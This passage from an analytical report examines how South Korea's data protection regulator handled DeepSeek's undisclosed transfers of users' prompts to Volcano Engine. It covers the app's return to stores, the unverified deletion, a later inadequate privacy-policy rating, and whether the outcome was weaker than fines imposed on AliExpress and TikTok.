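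If DeepSeek refused, the PIPC could open a formal investigation or take other measures (Lee, 2025, *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, MLex).

Only the corrective recommendations could become an order in this way. DeepSeek had to report on the domestic representative, the children's data and its security, but the order did not oblige it to act on them. It could still have had duties on these points under PIPA itself. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, describes a single "corrective order" that also required DeepSeek to appoint a domestic representative, but the press accounts of the PIPC's briefing do not support that.

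### The return on 28 April

DeepSeek could return to the app stores without waiting for the 60-day report. At the April briefing, Nam Seok said that if the company "accepts and implements" the corrective recommendations, it should be able to decide for itself when to resume downloads. He explained that the company had suspended downloads voluntarily, so the PIPC had no order to lift.

DeepSeek made the app available again four days later, on 28 April. It published the Korean privacy policy on its website while downloads were still unavailable, Asia Business Daily reported. Later that day, people in South Korea could again download the app from Apple's and Google's stores.

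Reports differ on whether DeepSeek had accepted all the recommendations. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) says the company had formally notified the PIPC that it accepted them. Asia Business Daily says it had "partially accepted" them. The difference matters because a corrective recommendation that DeepSeek had not accepted would not have become an order.

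Lee's account is the better guide to the legal position because it refers to a specific document. Asia Business Daily does not name any recommendation that DeepSeek rejected. It lists the steps the company had taken by that day, including the deletion of prompts, which it notes the PIPC had not verified. "Partially" therefore seems to describe how much DeepSeek had visibly done, and the company could have accepted the recommendations in full before carrying them all out.

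The table shows what DeepSeek had done about each recommendation by 28 April and who was in a position to check.

| Recommendation | DeepSeek's response by 28 April | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for transfers | Listed four recipients and offered a right to refuse | Anyone could read the terms; the PIPC had to judge whether they were sufficient |
| Deletion of prompts | No public account of it | The PIPC, once it had documents |
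| Korean-language policy | Published | Anyone |
| 2024 protection measures | Agreed to follow them | Mainly the PIPC |
| Children's data | Added an age check; no public account of any deletion | Anyone could try the age check; only the PIPC could ask for proof of deletion |
| Security | Fixed several weaknesses reported in the foreign media | Analysts for the app; the PIPC for DeepSeek's own systems |
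| Domestic representative | Law firm in place for dealings with the PIPC | The PIPC; users, by contacting the representative |

In February the PIPC said it would inspect the service thoroughly during the suspension "to ensure full compliance", according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025). The app returned before the PIPC could know whether DeepSeek had fully complied. Nam's conditions included implementing the corrective recommendations, but the PIPC had to trust that DeepSeek had carried out the deletion.

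### Whether Volcano Engine deleted the prompts

On the day downloads resumed, a PIPC official said the commission had not yet verified the deletion, which "can only be confirmed after receiving the relevant materials".

DeepSeek would have to supply the "relevant materials", and much of their content would have to come from Volcano Engine, which held the copies. They might include DeepSeek's instruction to delete the prompts, a certificate from Volcano Engine and records from the storage system showing the deletion. These documents could reveal an incomplete deletion, for example if the records covered only some of the dates on which DeepSeek had sent prompts, but they could not rule out a backup or a copy on a system nobody had mentioned. An inspector with access to Volcano Engine's systems could look for those, but the PIPC has no power to enter a company's premises in China.

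Any regulator that tells a company to delete data has to rely to some extent on the company's own records. But the PIPC was also relying on a second company, which had no direct relationship with the users and, as far as the published accounts show, had made no commitment to the PIPC.

### What the PIPC has published since

DeepSeek's report was due in late June 2025, whether the 60 days ran from the PIPC's announcement or from the app's return. Neither the report nor the results of the PIPC's two promised checks appear to be public. The PIPC's *Notice / Press Release* page lists ten English-language releases from 11 July to 9 September 2025. One is about examinations of five other major apps, and no title mentions DeepSeek. This does not show that the PIPC skipped the checks, since it may have carried them out later, announced them only in Korean or not published the results.

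The tracker Digital Policy Alert marks the case as "concluded" on 27 November 2025, based on a statement the PIPC made in the final round of the 2025 Proactive Administration Best Case Competition, a contest for good practice in public administration. The tracker describes the statement as an "investigation finding" covering DeepSeek's "voluntary suspension and corrective implementation". This suggests the PIPC regarded the case as a success and believed DeepSeek had made changes. But officials in such a contest have an incentive to present their work favourably, and a presentation there is not a compliance decision. The tracker's label is therefore weak evidence that the PIPC had formally closed the case, and even weaker evidence that Volcano Engine had deleted the prompts.

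Two weeks later the PIPC reported that companies and institutions had carried out, or submitted plans to carry out, 103 of the 108 corrective orders, recommendations and publication orders with deadlines in the first half of 2025, or about 95%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). DeepSeek may be in this total, because its deadline seems to have fallen a few days before the end of June and the total includes recommendations that followed preliminary inspections, such as those to Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. But the article does not name DeepSeek among its examples. Even if the PIPC counted DeepSeek among the 103, that would not show that the prompts had been deleted, because submitting a plan was enough to be counted.

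### The inadequate rating and the reply in Chinese

In June 2025 the PIPC chose DeepSeek as one of 50 services for its yearly assessment of privacy policies, along with services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and Nike, according to MLex's *OpenAI, DeepSeek among businesses to face privacy-policy review in South Korea* (2025). Experts judged whether each policy properly covered the items that PIPA requires, and a panel of 100 members of the public judged how easy each policy was to find and understand.

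The average score was 71, up from 57.9 the year before, Digital Today reported. Overseas companies tended to do worse than domestic ones on readability and accessibility, partly because some explained users' rights only in English. Across all services, what companies told people during use matched the privacy policy in only 53% of cases.

The PIPC rated DeepSeek inadequate. The rating became public in September 2026, when NewsTomato reported on the PIPC's follow-up of companies that had received it. DeepSeek's Korean policy had been online for about six weeks when the PIPC chose the 50 services, so the assessors probably judged the text that DeepSeek had written to satisfy the PIPC.

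A policy can contain every legally required item and still be hard to read or find, so the rating does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek's policy broke the law. The published accounts don't give its scores on the separate criteria. Nam had said in April 2025 that if DeepSeek followed the recommendations, its practices would meet the standards of Korean law. The inadequate rating later that year suggests that either the company had not followed them well or its policy met the legal minimum without being much use to readers.

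The follow-up also tested how companies dealt with people who wanted to exercise their privacy rights. DeepSeek answered an enquiry from South Korea in Chinese, and Tesla Korea answered in English. Wrtn Technologies, a South Korean AI company, did not answer. On 9 September 2026 the PIPC recommended that all three improve how they receive and handle such requests.

Under DeepSeek's Korean policy, users refuse overseas transfers by email, so a user who gets a reply in the wrong language may be unable to tell whether the company has agreed, refused or asked for more information. The finding about reply language is some of the firmest evidence about the period after the app's return, because it comes from the PIPC's own check of DeepSeek's conduct rather than the company's account. It has no bearing on the prompts at Volcano Engine.

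### Whether the outcome was too weak

The PIPC did not fine DeepSeek for sending people's prompts to another company without telling them, but it has fined other companies for comparable conduct. In July 2024 it fined the Chinese shopping platform AliExpress 1.97 billion won for passing South Korean shoppers' details to sellers in other countries without disclosing it, Min writes. It also made AliExpress rewrite its privacy policy and change how customers close their accounts. In July 2026 it fined TikTok 10.3 billion won (about $7 million) for collecting data on what 9.45 million users did on other companies' websites and apps, and using it for advertising, without properly notifying them, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026).

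AliExpress is the closer comparison, because that case also centered on undisclosed transfers abroad. The PIPC treated DeepSeek more leniently largely because the regulator had chosen a preliminary inspection over a formal investigation. A fine might also have been modest, because DeepSeek's chatbot was free. PIPA caps the surcharge at 2 billion won, about what AliExpress paid, when a company has no sales or the PIPC cannot readily calculate them.

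The PIPC also asked for only limited deletion. In January 2025 it had ordered Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to destroy a model built from the data of 40 million users of the South Korean service Kakao Pay. It did not ask DeepSeek to destroy models trained on South Korean users' prompts. But Alipay had built its model from data that Kakao Pay had sent abroad unlawfully, whereas the PIPC had not objected to DeepSeek's training on prompts as such.

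The PIPC defends its approach partly on the grounds of speed. By the time it published its findings, DeepSeek had introduced the training opt-out and blocked new transfers of prompts. A formal investigation might have taken longer, and a company facing a fine has more reason to contest the facts than to admit them. But the transfers continued until 10 April, and the PIPC did not use its power to order a halt.

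Stronger measures in Europe achieved less, which lends some support to the PIPC's approach. Christakis and Raj report that Italy's ban was still in force a year later, and DeepSeek did not appoint a representative in the EU until late May 2025. In Germany, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps, stop the transfers to China or make them lawful. When the company did not comply, the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both kept it in their German stores.

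Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's greater cooperation in South Korea partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. If they are right, fines on other companies helped the gentle approach work, and the DeepSeek case does not show that regulators can do without fines. DeepSeek may also have cared more about the South Korean market, in which case the same approach could fail with a company that cared less.

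Nam also argued that the PIPC would monitor DeepSeek more thoroughly through the company's domestic representative, and would cooperate with regulators abroad to protect data that had left the country. A representative saves the PIPC from emailing a company's headquarters, as it had to in January 2025, but does not guarantee that users get help. In the 2026 follow-up, people who telephoned about privacy at OpenAI and Nike, both of which had domestic representatives, were told to send an email and then received no reply.

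Cooperation between regulators is the weakest part of the defence for the old prompts. Neither the PIPC nor the British, French and Irish authorities it consulted in February can inspect Volcano Engine in Beijing. A Chinese authority could, but there is no public sign that one did.

A fine would not have solved that problem either, because the PIPC would still have depended on documents from China to confirm the deletion. It would have punished DeepSeek for the past transfers and perhaps deterred other companies. A stronger criticism is that the PIPC has not published what it found when it checked. Even without imposing a fine, it could have said which documents it received and what they covered.

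The lack of a deterrent matters because another foreign company could launch in South Korea before checking the country's law. DeepSeek lost about ten weeks of new downloads but kept its existing users. According to GRC Report, the PIPC issued a pre-launch "Compliance Checklist for Foreign Business Operators" to help companies avoid the same mistakes. The checklist therefore seems to have been published, though the other press accounts of the April announcement do not mention it. GRC Report describes it as being for foreign businesses in general, not AI developers in particular.

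In July 2026 the government set out a plan to look for risks before anything goes wrong, according to *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환* (안, 2026). Companies that invest more in security than the law requires, or that detect and report incidents quickly, would pay smaller fines. Those that commit serious or repeated violations could be fined up to 10% of their sales, compared with the 3% that DeepSeek risked in 2025.
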